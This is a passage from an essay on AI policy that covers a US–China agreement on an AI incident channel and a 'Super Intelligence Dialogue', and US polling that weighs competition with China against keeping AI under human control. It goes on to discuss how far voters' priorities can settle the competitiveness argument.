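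Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed at their September summit to a channel for handling AI incidents, although the meeting produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Such talks could help each side judge what the other will do, but they don't penalize cheating.

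### Can voters settle the argument?

Just under half of US adults consider competing with China an extremely or very important goal for AI policy, while about eight in ten say the same of keeping AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans rated human control similarly but differed more on competition with other countries.

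These answers show that the competitiveness argument is unpopular, but not that it is wrong. A poll can't establish whether trading would move abroad or China would match a pause. If limits on agents did eliminate many jobs, people who also want the government to protect workers might reconsider.

But the argument also depends on the value judgment that falling behind would be worse than the harm from moving too fast, and voters' priorities are relevant to that judgment. In the Fox News poll, most voters preferred caution even when the alternative was staying ahead of China, though nobody told them what they would give up by being cautious. It would be more useful to ask people whether they would accept a specific loss, such as being 1 percent poorer in ten years, in return for a right to have a person decide their benefit claim.
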